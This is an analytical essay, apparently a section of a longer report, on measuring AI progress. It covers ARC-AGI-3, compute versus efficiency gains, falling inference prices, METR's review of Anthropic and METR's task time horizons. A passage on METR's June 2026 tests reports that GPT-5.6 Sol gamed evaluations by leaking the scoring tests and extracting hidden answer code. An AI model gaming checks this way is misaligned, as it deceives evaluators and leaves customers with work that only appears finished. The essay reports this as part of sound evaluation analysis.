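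Some of the earlier gap between people and models may have come from vision rather than learning. *DiG-bench* (2026), a test of discovering rules in text games, converted five public ARC-AGI-3 games to text. In these versions, people no longer needed fewer steps than models. ARC Prize had argued that perception wasn't holding models back, since Opus 4.6 could win with the right harness. The two findings are compatible because that harness, the Duke harness, let the model analyse the grid by running code. However, five games are a small sample, and some of the original puzzles were too spatial to translate exactly.

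### Had the models practised on similar games?

By Chollet's definition, a high score means less if the model already had a lot of relevant knowledge. He wrote in his 2019 paper that "AI systems with more extensive priors should not be benchmarked using such a test." Frontier models are trained on far more text than any person has read, although general text wouldn't include the rules of a newly invented game. Training on thousands of similar games could help much more.

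ARC Prize believes this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, in which the test-taker had to find the rule that transforms one coloured grid into another. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used the benchmark's usual code for colours, such as 3 for green, though the prompt didn't include it. A developer could generate millions of puzzles in that style, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning. The model might then do well on private puzzles it had never seen, because they would no longer be very different from the ones it trained on.

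Some evidence suggests a similar effect in Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes the model's results on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor by far less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common rules, it stated the hidden rules before making a move, but it did worse than the older model on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning says this is consistent with training on games of the same genre, but the Witness results can't show what data Anthropic used.

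These findings show why the score can't rule out that OpenAI trained Astra on lookalike games, though they don't establish that it did. The most useful follow-up would be to run Astra on puzzles like Ning's, especially those with unusual combinations of rules. If it learned them as efficiently as it learned ARC-AGI-3, practice on the format would be a poor explanation for its success on the benchmark.

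### After ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize said from the start that a near-perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it repeated this when Astra got one. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and a test built from one family of games can't cover all of those skills. But ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* calls the games the "lowest common denominator" of novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation, and says real tasks make the same demands. If so, a system must be able to pass the test to be AGI, though passing isn't enough, and Astra's score has removed one good reason for saying that current systems can't reach AGI.

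Researchers still use the games. *VISTA* (October 2026) tests a visual harness for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games. Such work can improve harnesses, but ARC Prize warns against treating public scores as progress toward AGI, and it released a program that scores 100% on those games by replaying people's moves. For the next benchmark, ARC Prize is considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI systems' ability to improve themselves. Both would be harder to score than a game because there may be no fixed goal or human baseline.

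### Learning that lasts

ARC-AGI-3 measures learning over a very short period. People who solved a game took a median of 8.1 minutes, and a model's notes last only until the game ends. A new employee keeps learning for months, and eventually needs fewer instructions and makes fewer mistakes.

A deployed model's weights don't change as it works. Anything it learns about a company's files or a manager's preferences has to stay in its context (the text it can process at one time) or in notes that the harness saves. If a new session starts without those notes, the model has only what it learned in training.

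Chollet's 2019 framework distinguishes an intelligent system, which produces skills, from a "skill program", which is a frozen version of what the system has learned about a task. In his example, the process that trains a neural network to play a game is the intelligent system, and the finished network is the skill program. By analogy, a deployed language model looks like a very broad skill program. The analogy isn't perfect, because Astra works out new games without further training. It can produce new skills, but they are lost unless somebody saves them.

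Updating a system's weights after each day's work could help it learn new tasks, but it could also damage old abilities, because neural networks store everything they learn in the same set of weights. An assistant that learned a company's filing system, for example, could become worse at arithmetic. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026) cites this "catastrophic" forgetting as one of many aspects of deep learning that are regular enough to predict.

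In 2025, Hendrycks and his colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of zero for storing long-term memories and described long context as a way of working around the gap. But Greg Brockman thinks it hardly matters where a system keeps its memories, and OpenAI's experiment with Sol supports his view, at least over the length of a game. With identical weights, better memory alone nearly tripled the score.

Notes can also include programs. ARC Prize ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness in which it could write and run code. In the maze game, Astra began with a program for finding its way around. It then added programs for combat and for the moving patrols, and another that checked its predictions against what happened. An agent could save tools like these and reuse them later. It could also give copies to a thousand other agents, whereas people have to teach each new colleague separately. This kind of memory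 might be enough for jobs whose lessons can go into a file, and in some ways it might be better than a person's.

It's less clear that notes can replace learning that people find hard to put into words. An experienced editor may know that a paragraph is wrong long before they can say why. Notes from months of work would also contain mistakes and outdated instructions, and the model would have to find the right notes at the right moment. Astra couldn't do this perfectly on the Standard harness even within one small game. A larger context has room for more notes, but it doesn't ensure that the model learns the right lesson from them.

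A fair test would give a model a long series of related jobs, such as handling one firm's accounts for several months, and let it keep any files it created. A second copy, with its files erased after each job, and a new employee would do the same work. If the copy that kept its files improved about as much as the employee, Brockman would be right that the location of the memories is a detail. If it stopped improving after a few days while the employee kept getting better, current systems would still lack an ability that most jobs require, even if they can learn a new game quickly.

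## How much of the progress is bought with compute

A developer can get better results from a model in three ways. It can use more compute for training, which it pays for once per model. It can let the model use more compute for inference, which somebody pays for on every task. Or it can find a better method that needs less of either. People who call frontier AI a compute-intensive product are claiming that the first two account for most of the gain.

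Many enthusiasts agree that compute matters a lot. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* describes compute scaling as "the key to AI progress" and forecasts abundant digital services built on AI by the end of the decade. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. The two camps disagree about how much progress would continue if compute spending stopped growing.

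The three sources of gain are hard to separate. Reinforcement learning uses training compute, but it often teaches a model to reason at greater length, which increases inference compute too. A developer can also use more compute to train a small model so that it needs less to run.

### Steady scores and multiplying costs

On many tests, a model's score rises with the logarithm of the computing it uses, at least until the score nears the maximum. Each equal step up the scale then requires multiplying the spending. Suppose that every tenfold increase in spending adds 10 points, and compare two invented companies:

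| Year | Score of both companies | Company A's cost per task | Company B's cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| 2 | 60 | $1 | $0.10 |
| 3 | 70 | $10 | $0.10 |
| 4 | 80 | $100 | $0.10 |

Company A keeps the same method and spends ten times as much per task each year. Company B keeps its spending flat, but each year it finds a way to get the same result for a tenth of the cost. A chart of their scores would show the same straight line for both, although after three years A pays 1,000 times as much per task as B.

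Real developers both increase their spending and improve their efficiency. If a third company multiplied each by five every year, its score would rise by 14 points a year. If it kept its spending constant, its score would still rise by 7. A reader who sees only the scores can't tell which of these companies produced them.

*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) gives a small example of the effect of inference compute. On one software problem in its original wording, a coding agent succeeded 47% of the time at low thinking effort and 99% at high effort. Across ten more structured descriptions of the same problem, it succeeded 99.6% of the time. Clearer instructions helped about as much as the extra thinking, so in this case the compute was making up for a poorly written request.

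### The price of a fixed result

If better methods matter, a given score should get cheaper over time. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tested this with data from April 2024 to November 2025. They calculated the price of running each model on a benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens it used by the lowest price per token available at the time. They concentrated on best-value models, leaving out any that an earlier model had beaten on both score and price. The price of a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, and on a set of competition mathematics problems. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified was similar, but it came from only 13 data points, too few to establish that the price fell at all.

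Epoch AI's *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. It estimates that this cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or a factor of 13 a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) compares this to the price of a new car dropping from $50,000 to $296 in two years.

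In their best-known example, which Tabarrok (2026) repeats in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 a question in January 2025, and GPT-5.6 Luna did roughly as well for $0.0004 in mid-2026. That is a 725-fold drop in under 18 months, or about 80-fold a year, six times the average rate. The decline has slowed. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zekada benzeri görülmemiş ucuzlama rallisi* reports Epoch's finding that costs fell by 66% a quarter at first and by 32% after two years, or from about 75-fold a year to a little under 5-fold.

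Other ways of measuring the price give a much smaller fall. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combined 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale built from benchmark scores. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at a given level of capability fell by about 40% a year, with a plausible range of 10% to 59%. The average posted price rose slightly. Buyers got more for their money because new models were more capable than the ones they replaced and cost about the same.

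| Estimate | What it follows | Period | Price falls each year by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a benchmark on best-value models | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 10 |
| Roodman | Cheapest way to reach a score on five benchmarks | Since 2023 | 13 |
| Zhu | Posted price per token across the market | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 |

The estimates differ mainly because they measure different things. Costs fall steeply for someone who always switches to the cheapest model that can do the job, while the typical model on the market improves in value much more slowly. Zhu's figure is also based on token prices, and a newer model may need more or fewer tokens to finish the same task. He tried to calculate a price per completed task too, but couldn't tell from his data whether it had risen or fallen. The data covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's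 list of the cheapest options, so they can't be used to test Epoch's estimate.

Contamination can also distort these estimates by making a model look like better value for money than it is. When Zhu removed six benchmarks he had flagged for possible contamination, the models' ranking hardly changed, but his estimates of how fast prices were falling dropped to roughly 30% a year. In his main analysis, the difference could have been due to chance.

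### How much of the fall comes from better methods

Prices can fall because methods improve, because chips get cheaper or because companies accept smaller profits. Gundlach and colleagues separated these by looking at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Sellers of these models compete with one another, so their prices should stay close to the cost of the hardware. On GPQA Diamond, the price of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year across all best-value models and 4.6-fold across the open ones. The researchers also used an earlier estimate that the hardware for a given amount of computing gets 30% cheaper each year, a factor of 1.43. Multiplying the parts together gives:

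5.3 ≈ 1.15 (competition) × 1.43 (hardware) × 3.2 (better methods)

On the mathematics problems, the same calculation gives:

11.7 ≈ 2.5 (competition) × 1.43 (hardware) × 3.3 (better methods)

Prices fell more than twice as fast in mathematics, but competition explains nearly all of the difference. The remaining decline, attributed to better methods, is about the same on both tests, which makes the main estimate of roughly threefold a year more believable. That estimate is still imprecise, ranging from 1.5 to 6.8 on GPQA Diamond, and it depends on choosing the best-value models. When the researchers included every open model, they found no improvement on GPQA Diamond after adjusting for cheaper hardware.

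"Better methods" here includes distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. The small model is cheap to run, but somebody has to pay for the large one first. Some of the threefold improvement may therefore depend on the same training budgets that sceptics have in mind.

### Why the best results still cost more

The cost of reaching a given score on these benchmarks fell, while the cost of running the best available model on them rose by a factor of between 3 and 18 a year. For example, if the price of a token falls tenfold but a slightly higher score takes a hundred times as many tokens, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

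Gundlach and colleagues then estimated how much scores would have improved at a fixed cost. On GPQA Diamond, their results imply that a best-value model scoring 50% would be followed a year later by one scoring about 79%. If the cost were held constant, the later model would score about 66%. On the scale they used, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%, about half of the progress was associated with higher spending.

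Spending mattered less in mathematics and coding. Record-setting models improved only 14% faster in mathematics and 12% faster in coding than best-value models after the adjustment for cost, compared with 48% faster on GPQA Diamond. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning helped with mathematics and coding without directly raising inference costs. If so, gains depended least on higher inference spending in tasks where a computer can check the answers.

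Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies the costs of AI, is less optimistic about reinforcement learning. He argues that it makes new tasks possible largely by teaching a model to make good use of longer outputs. If so, the developer's spending on training covers only part of the cost of the ability, because users will also pay for the longer outputs each time they use it.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* accepts much of this. When a model can already solve a task by thinking longer, letting it think often seems more efficient than training it further. But the paper adds that harder tasks often need more steps anyway, so longer thinking doesn't necessarily mean the method is inefficient. A person also takes longer to write a report than a sentence. There is little evidence on how reinforcement learning scales, and much of the data available to Ord's critics and supporters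 comes from o1 and o3. Epoch thinks reinforcement learning has probably become substantially more efficient since those models.

The disagreement depends partly on which estimate of the price decline is right. If prices fall tenfold a year, a task that costs $100 today will cost $1 in two years, and the burden will be temporary. At Zhu's rate, the task would still cost about $36.

How long the recent gains from reinforcement learning can continue is also uncertain. A company that devotes only 1% of its compute budget to reinforcement learning can increase that amount fiftyfold by raising the share to half. After that, it can grow only as fast as the budget does. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026 on results from the nonprofit evaluator METR, predicted for this reason that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027. METR has since found the opposite at one company, though the period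 covered by the prediction has another year left.

### What Astra costs to use

OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra at release, compared with $4 and $20 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both prices are 2.5 times the old ones, an increase of 150%, not the 250% that Live Science reports.

Astra's price per token was 2.5 times Sol's, but the cost of a task rose by less. In tests by Artificial Analysis, Astra used about 10% fewer output tokens than Sol on general intelligence evaluations and cost about 75% more per task. Cutting every part of the bill by 10% would have left the cost at 2.25 times Sol's, so Astra probably saved on input as well. The two models got the same score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, so a customer who cared only about that index would have paid 75% more for no improvement. Researchers at Artificial Analysis questioned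 whether AI companies were using brute force to get small gains.

On software engineering benchmarks, by contrast, Astra used about a third as many tokens as Sol and scored slightly higher. At 2.5 times the price per token, a task would cost about 17% less, assuming a similar mix of input and output. Astra therefore looks like a better method on the coding index, even though it looks more expensive with no real improvement on the other.

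Price is also a poor measure of how much compute a model uses, because OpenAI can charge whatever customers will pay. On 17 November, less than three months later, it released GPT-6.2 Astra with token prices 20% below the original's.

IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, at about 5% of the estimated cost per task. OpenAI ran Astra at its "xhigh" reasoning setting and compared it with Fable at its maximum. As in the invented example, the last few points at a maximum setting can account for most of the cost, so Fable might have scored nearly as well for much less. Also, Astra's score covers all 122 tasks, but Fable's covers only 113 because the leaderboard excluded nine on which a fallback model was used.

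OpenAI's comparison with its own earlier model is more useful. GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points while costing less than a third as much. Its price per token is 80% of the old one, which explains only a small part of the saving. The new model must also have used well under half as many tokens, again assuming a similar mix. These are OpenAI's figures, and nobody outside the company knows how much it spent on training to achieve them. But a sceptic who attributes every gain to higher spending on inference wouldn't expect this result.

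### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Most of this evidence concerns the price of using models. METR had a rare chance to study how a company makes them. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its researchers examined internal data at Anthropic, including the scores of unreleased models, records of training compute and about 15 staff interviews. They published their report on 5 November, and the AI blog thezvi quotes it at length.

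METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). After considering its other evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. Anthropic had previously reported a speed-up of 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR got a higher number because it included newer models that the company hadn't released. Three of these had finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

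METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. To explain a doubling in the rate of progress, compute would have had to start growing faster than before, and METR says it didn't. But Anthropic had been increasing its compute for years, and that growth may well explain much of the earlier rate of progress, so METR's finding doesn't mean that training compute was unimportant.

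METR's best guess is that about 80% of the acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Suppose progress used to run at 1 unit a year and now runs at 1.9. About 0.7 of the extra 0.9 units would then come from AI, which is a little under two-fifths of current progress. The rest would come from other sources, including continuing growth in compute.

Using AI for research also takes compute. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they mostly use Claude as an assistant, and Rodriguez's *AI is now building AI twice as fast* quotes one who said people give it ten ideas at once and see which ones work. Each attempt uses inference and may require an experiment on expensive chips. Some of the progress attributed to AI speeding up research can therefore also be attributed to Anthropic's spending on compute.

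Readers can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential material, removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that this makes METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. That is a reasonable motive for secrecy, but the public still has to rely on METR's judgement about the question that matters here.

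Some of the evidence that Anthropic did allow METR to publish is weak. In informal polls, staff using the best internal model estimated on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers very little weight because people had answered quickly, and because a researcher who finishes one part of a job much sooner may still have to wait for the rest.

### Other explanations for the acceleration

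Ord thinks the benchmark scores support a smaller speed-up. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and a larger run usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Suppose Anthropic's models used to gain 10 points a year and gained 19 in the past year. If 5 of those points came from a single jump, the underlying rate would be 14, or 1.4 times the old one, which is Ord's estimate. On his reading, more than half of the apparent acceleration came from buying more compute, which Anthropic would have to do again on a larger scale to get the same benefit.

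Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the scores were the main evidence Anthropic hadn't redacted, not METR's main reason for its conclusion. He's right that an objection to the public evidence doesn't refute the private evidence. But readers who can't see the private evidence can't tell how well it addresses Ord's objection. For them, 1.4 is still plausible, and it falls within METR's range.

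Others doubt that Anthropic's past is a good baseline. The speed-up looks smaller when Anthropic's models are compared with other companies' models, which suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up. METR also acknowledged that progress between 2023 and 2025 might have been unusually slow. The economist Karthik Tadepalli examined public data expecting to cast doubt on METR's result but, according to Rodriguez, ended up convinced. METR got roughly the same answer using different statistical methods and sets of benchmarks, so the choice of test probably didn't produce the result.

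The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano offer an explanation closer to the sceptic's. Naam reports in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that they found faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This doesn't contradict METR, which ruled out only faster growth in training compute. A company's inputs also include its staff, its data, and the computing it uses for experiments and for running its own models.

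METR did consider some of these. Rodriguez says it concluded that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it had lasted. Spending on AI assistance is harder to classify. If Anthropic pays for a million dollars' worth of Claude's work on its next model, an economist can count the spending as an input, and METR can count the work as a contribution from AI. Imas and Garicano's analysis doesn't establish how much of the gain came from AI, so the two accounts may be closer than they seem. They would conflict if the same increase in spending would have produced the same acceleration without AI that could do useful research. Nobody has published the data needed to find out.

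Even the most generous estimate applies only to tasks with clear instructions and results that are easy to grade. METR said its index might therefore overstate the real improvement. The index might also miss some progress, since scores on mathematics benchmarks haven't accelerated much even though AI has helped solve famous open problems.

### What a large bill implies about ability

A large bill doesn't show that an ability is narrow. Even under Chollet's definition, it is evidence of inefficient learning rather than narrowness.

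The sceptic would have much better evidence if the gains disappeared at a fixed cost, because that would show that developers had only been moving along an existing curve, as Company A does. But the gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured shrank by about half on the science test and by much less on the other two.

This is strong evidence against the claim that all the progress comes from inference spending, but we can infer much less from it about training. A model may do more within the same budget because of a clever idea or because its training run cost ten times as much as the last one, and the customer's bill is the same either way. A better test would be to train new models with today's methods on the training budget of two years ago. Companies probably know roughly how such models would perform, because they run small experiments before committing to large ones, but they have little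 reason to tell their competitors.

Without those results, the safest conclusion is that better methods account for a substantial part of the improvement, and that nobody outside the companies knows how much of the improvement would continue if training budgets were frozen. If methods really improve threefold a year without help from larger models, progress could continue for a long time after spending levels off. If many of the improvements come from using expensive models to train cheaper ones, or from running AI systems to search for new methods, a freeze would slow progress from better methods as well as progress from larger models.

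## How long tasks go in tests and in real work

The cost of a task matters only if the agent finishes it. Most paid work takes hours or days, and a model that can answer a hard question in one go may still make a mistake in a long series of steps. METR, the nonprofit that examined Anthropic's data, created the best-known measure of how well models handle long tasks, called the time horizon. It is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

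### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method:

1. METR collects tasks in software and research engineering, from very short ones to ones that take many hours, and times skilled people doing them.
2. AI agents attempt the same tasks, and METR records how often each agent succeeds.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time a person needs. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

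METR adds new models from time to time to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that also explains the fitting. The curve is logistic, which means that it slopes from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. In simplified form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and k is how sharply success drops as tasks get longer.

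An older measurement shows how this works. In December 2025, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Those two numbers make k about 0.58, and the rest of the curve follows:

| Time a person needs | Predicted success of Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 90% |
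| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 40 hours | 22% |

Each time a task doubles in length, the model's odds of success fall by about a third. The decline is gradual, so the model has some chance of completing even a week's work and some risk of failing at a task that takes a few minutes.

A five-hour horizon means that the model has even odds of completing tasks like METR's that take a person five hours. The model may finish much sooner, and it can't necessarily do every job that takes a person that long. An employer who can't check every result will care more about the 80% horizon, and even that allows one failure in five. Opus 4.5 set a record at 50%, but The Decoder notes that its 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models.

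### How much the estimates move

When METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks in January, the estimated 50% horizon of Opus 4.5 rose from 289 to 320 minutes. The 95% confidence interval narrowed but still ran from 170 to 729 minutes. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although neither model had changed. The revisions also shortened the horizon's estimated doubling time from 2023 onward, from 165 days to 131.

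The human times are also uncertain. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and it estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested how much such errors matter. If METR's times were systematically wrong by as much as people's speeds typically differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. That makes sense, because if every task took people twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon would double and the growth rate would stay the same.

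The estimated growth rate could be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best testers. Those tasks would look shorter than they are for an average tester, and recent models would look less impressive than they are. ErnestScribbler couldn't check this without more data from METR.

Equal multiples on METR's chart aren't equal steps in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. For the models, a task that takes a person 30 minutes was hardly any harder than one that takes 2 minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily again. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This may have exaggerated the progress of models whose horizons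 grew through the easier range, including GPT-4's successors, but it can't explain why horizons kept growing beyond 30 minutes.

Better models are harder to measure. METR has to give each model some tasks that it fails, or the data won't constrain the curve for long tasks. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval of 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks.

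### When a model breaks the rules

In June 2026 METR (2026) ran into a different problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same harness. On one task Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to score it. On another it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted these runs:

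| Treatment of the cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Excluding the runs removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the middle estimate is very imprecise. METR considers none of the three estimates robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of its rivals.

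The first number is more useful to anyone who wants the work done, because a program that passes the tests by reading the answers is useless to a customer. But that number may be too low as a measure of ability, since Sol might have been able to solve some of those tasks without reading the answers. The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, a difference of more than four and a half doublings. A single dot on a chart doesn't show how much the estimate can depend on the scoring rule.

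### The update of November 2026

METR reduced some of this uncertainty with a new collection of tasks. It includes tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, along with more open-ended work. METR published its latest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). MIT Technology Review covered them the same day, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises that coverage.

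The horizon on verifiable tasks is still growing exponentially, doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate that makes it ten times as long in a year. This is much faster than the seven months METR found in its first study, but slower than the 89 days it gave in January for models released since 2024. The comparison is loose because the task collections differ, but it doesn't suggest that the trend sped up during 2026.

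Longer tasks solve the problem of models passing every task, but they make the human completion times less certain, because it is expensive to have several skilled people spend weeks on the same job. A horizon of many days will depend mainly on someone's estimate of how long a person would take.

METR's open-ended tasks gave weaker results, which bear on the judgment that research requires.

### How test tasks differ from jobs

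Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of what its original tasks leave out. A computer scores every task, which limits how open-ended a task can be. The agent never has to coordinate or compete with others. It seldom has to conserve a scarce resource, and a single mistake seldom ruins the whole task. Lee adds that in a real workplace, one task usually connects to others, the goal may change, and people may disagree about whether the result is good.

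Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of office workers. This conclusion is too strong if performance at real work rises along with benchmark scores. AI companies have begun to publish data on whether it does.

### OpenAI's record of its own agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, covers research tasks that the company's staff gave to coding agents. From March to October, the share of tasks that agents completed rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. These are OpenAI's own estimates, but the company has little to gain from reporting that its agents fail most four-to-eight-hour tasks.

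Success varied a great deal with the kind of work. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, a Russian account of the post, supplies two of the rates below:

| Type of task | Share that agents completed on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
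| Writing code that runs models for users | 25% |

Agents did worst at writing code, which is supposed to be their strength. Some of the difference could come from length, since checking on a training run probably takes less time than writing part of a large system. But code in a working company also has to fit with other code, and an automatic test may not catch code that doesn't fit. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that seemingly finished assignments could contain mistakes that took people substantial work to correct.

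The same staff are using agents more and more. At the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of computing a day in October, up from $1,500 in September. In mid-August the figure was a little over $600, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. A researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth a day. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once.

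Researchers don't pay for the agents they use, so heavy use shows that they find the agents worth starting, but not how much they get from them. OpenAI therefore asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount and, in a separate question, 30% of the team's computing.

If a team of ten would be just as happy with six people and their agents, and output depends only on the number of people, each of the six must be doing the work of 1.67 people. The answer about computing implies a smaller gain, about 1.43 times. Both are far below the 12-fold productivity that Anthropic's staff reported in the informal polls METR discounted. The companies and questions differ, but people may answer more carefully when asked what they would give up than when asked how much faster they feel.

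The answer still comes from a survey, and nobody had to make the trade. Researchers may be reluctant to give up colleagues they like, which would make the answer too low. They may also misjudge how much the agents help them, as software developers did in an earlier METR trial.

### Naam's comparison

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks data like OpenAI's discredit the forecasts people have built on METR's chart. He puts the 80% success horizon in real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, which published a similar chart when it released its Gemini 4 Argon model.

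He compares these with estimates based on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Among models that METR has tested, an increase of about five points on the index corresponded to a doubling of the 80% horizon, so a model's index score can be used to estimate its horizon. The estimates are roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure, and roughly six hours for Google, 41 times as long as Google's.

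The 33-fold gap therefore depends on an extrapolated benchmark figure. The longest measured 80% horizon that Naam cites from METR's own chart is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, which is 15 times the OpenAI figure. The true gap could be larger than that, since OpenAI's staff were using newer models by October.

His 16 minutes looks reasonable. A curve like METR's, drawn through OpenAI's two published results for October, reaches 80% at about the same point. Doing this for March as well shows something that the success rates hide:

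| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| 50% horizon implied by the curve | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
| 80% horizon implied by the curve | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The last two rows are rough, particularly the bottom one, because two results on long tasks are weak evidence about 15-minute tasks. Naam's figure also includes an upward adjustment that this curve lacks. But the pattern agrees with his other main claim, that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. OpenAI's agents seem to have become much better at sometimes finishing long tasks but only slightly better at reliably finishing short ones.

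### Do the replies explain the gap?

The people METR timed were skilled programmers, but they didn't know the code they were working on. Someone who works with that code every day can be up to ten times faster. A job that METR would count as nine hours might therefore take less than an hour for the OpenAI researcher who would otherwise do it. The test results and the workplace reports may reflect the same level of AI ability, with task length measured by the time of people who know the code to different degrees.

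Naam acknowledges this and replies that the gap is much more than tenfold. He's right, but a tenfold difference in speed would still explain most of it, shrinking the 33-fold gap to about threefold and the 41-fold gap to about fourfold. If the horizon at work doubled as quickly as METR's, agents would close a threefold gap in about six months. But ten is the top of the range. If insiders are only three times faster than METR's testers, an 11-fold gap remains at OpenAI.

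This reply can't defend the forecasts if horizons grow more slowly in real work than in tests. Insiders' greater speed shortens every horizon by the same factor, so it doesn't change the growth rate.

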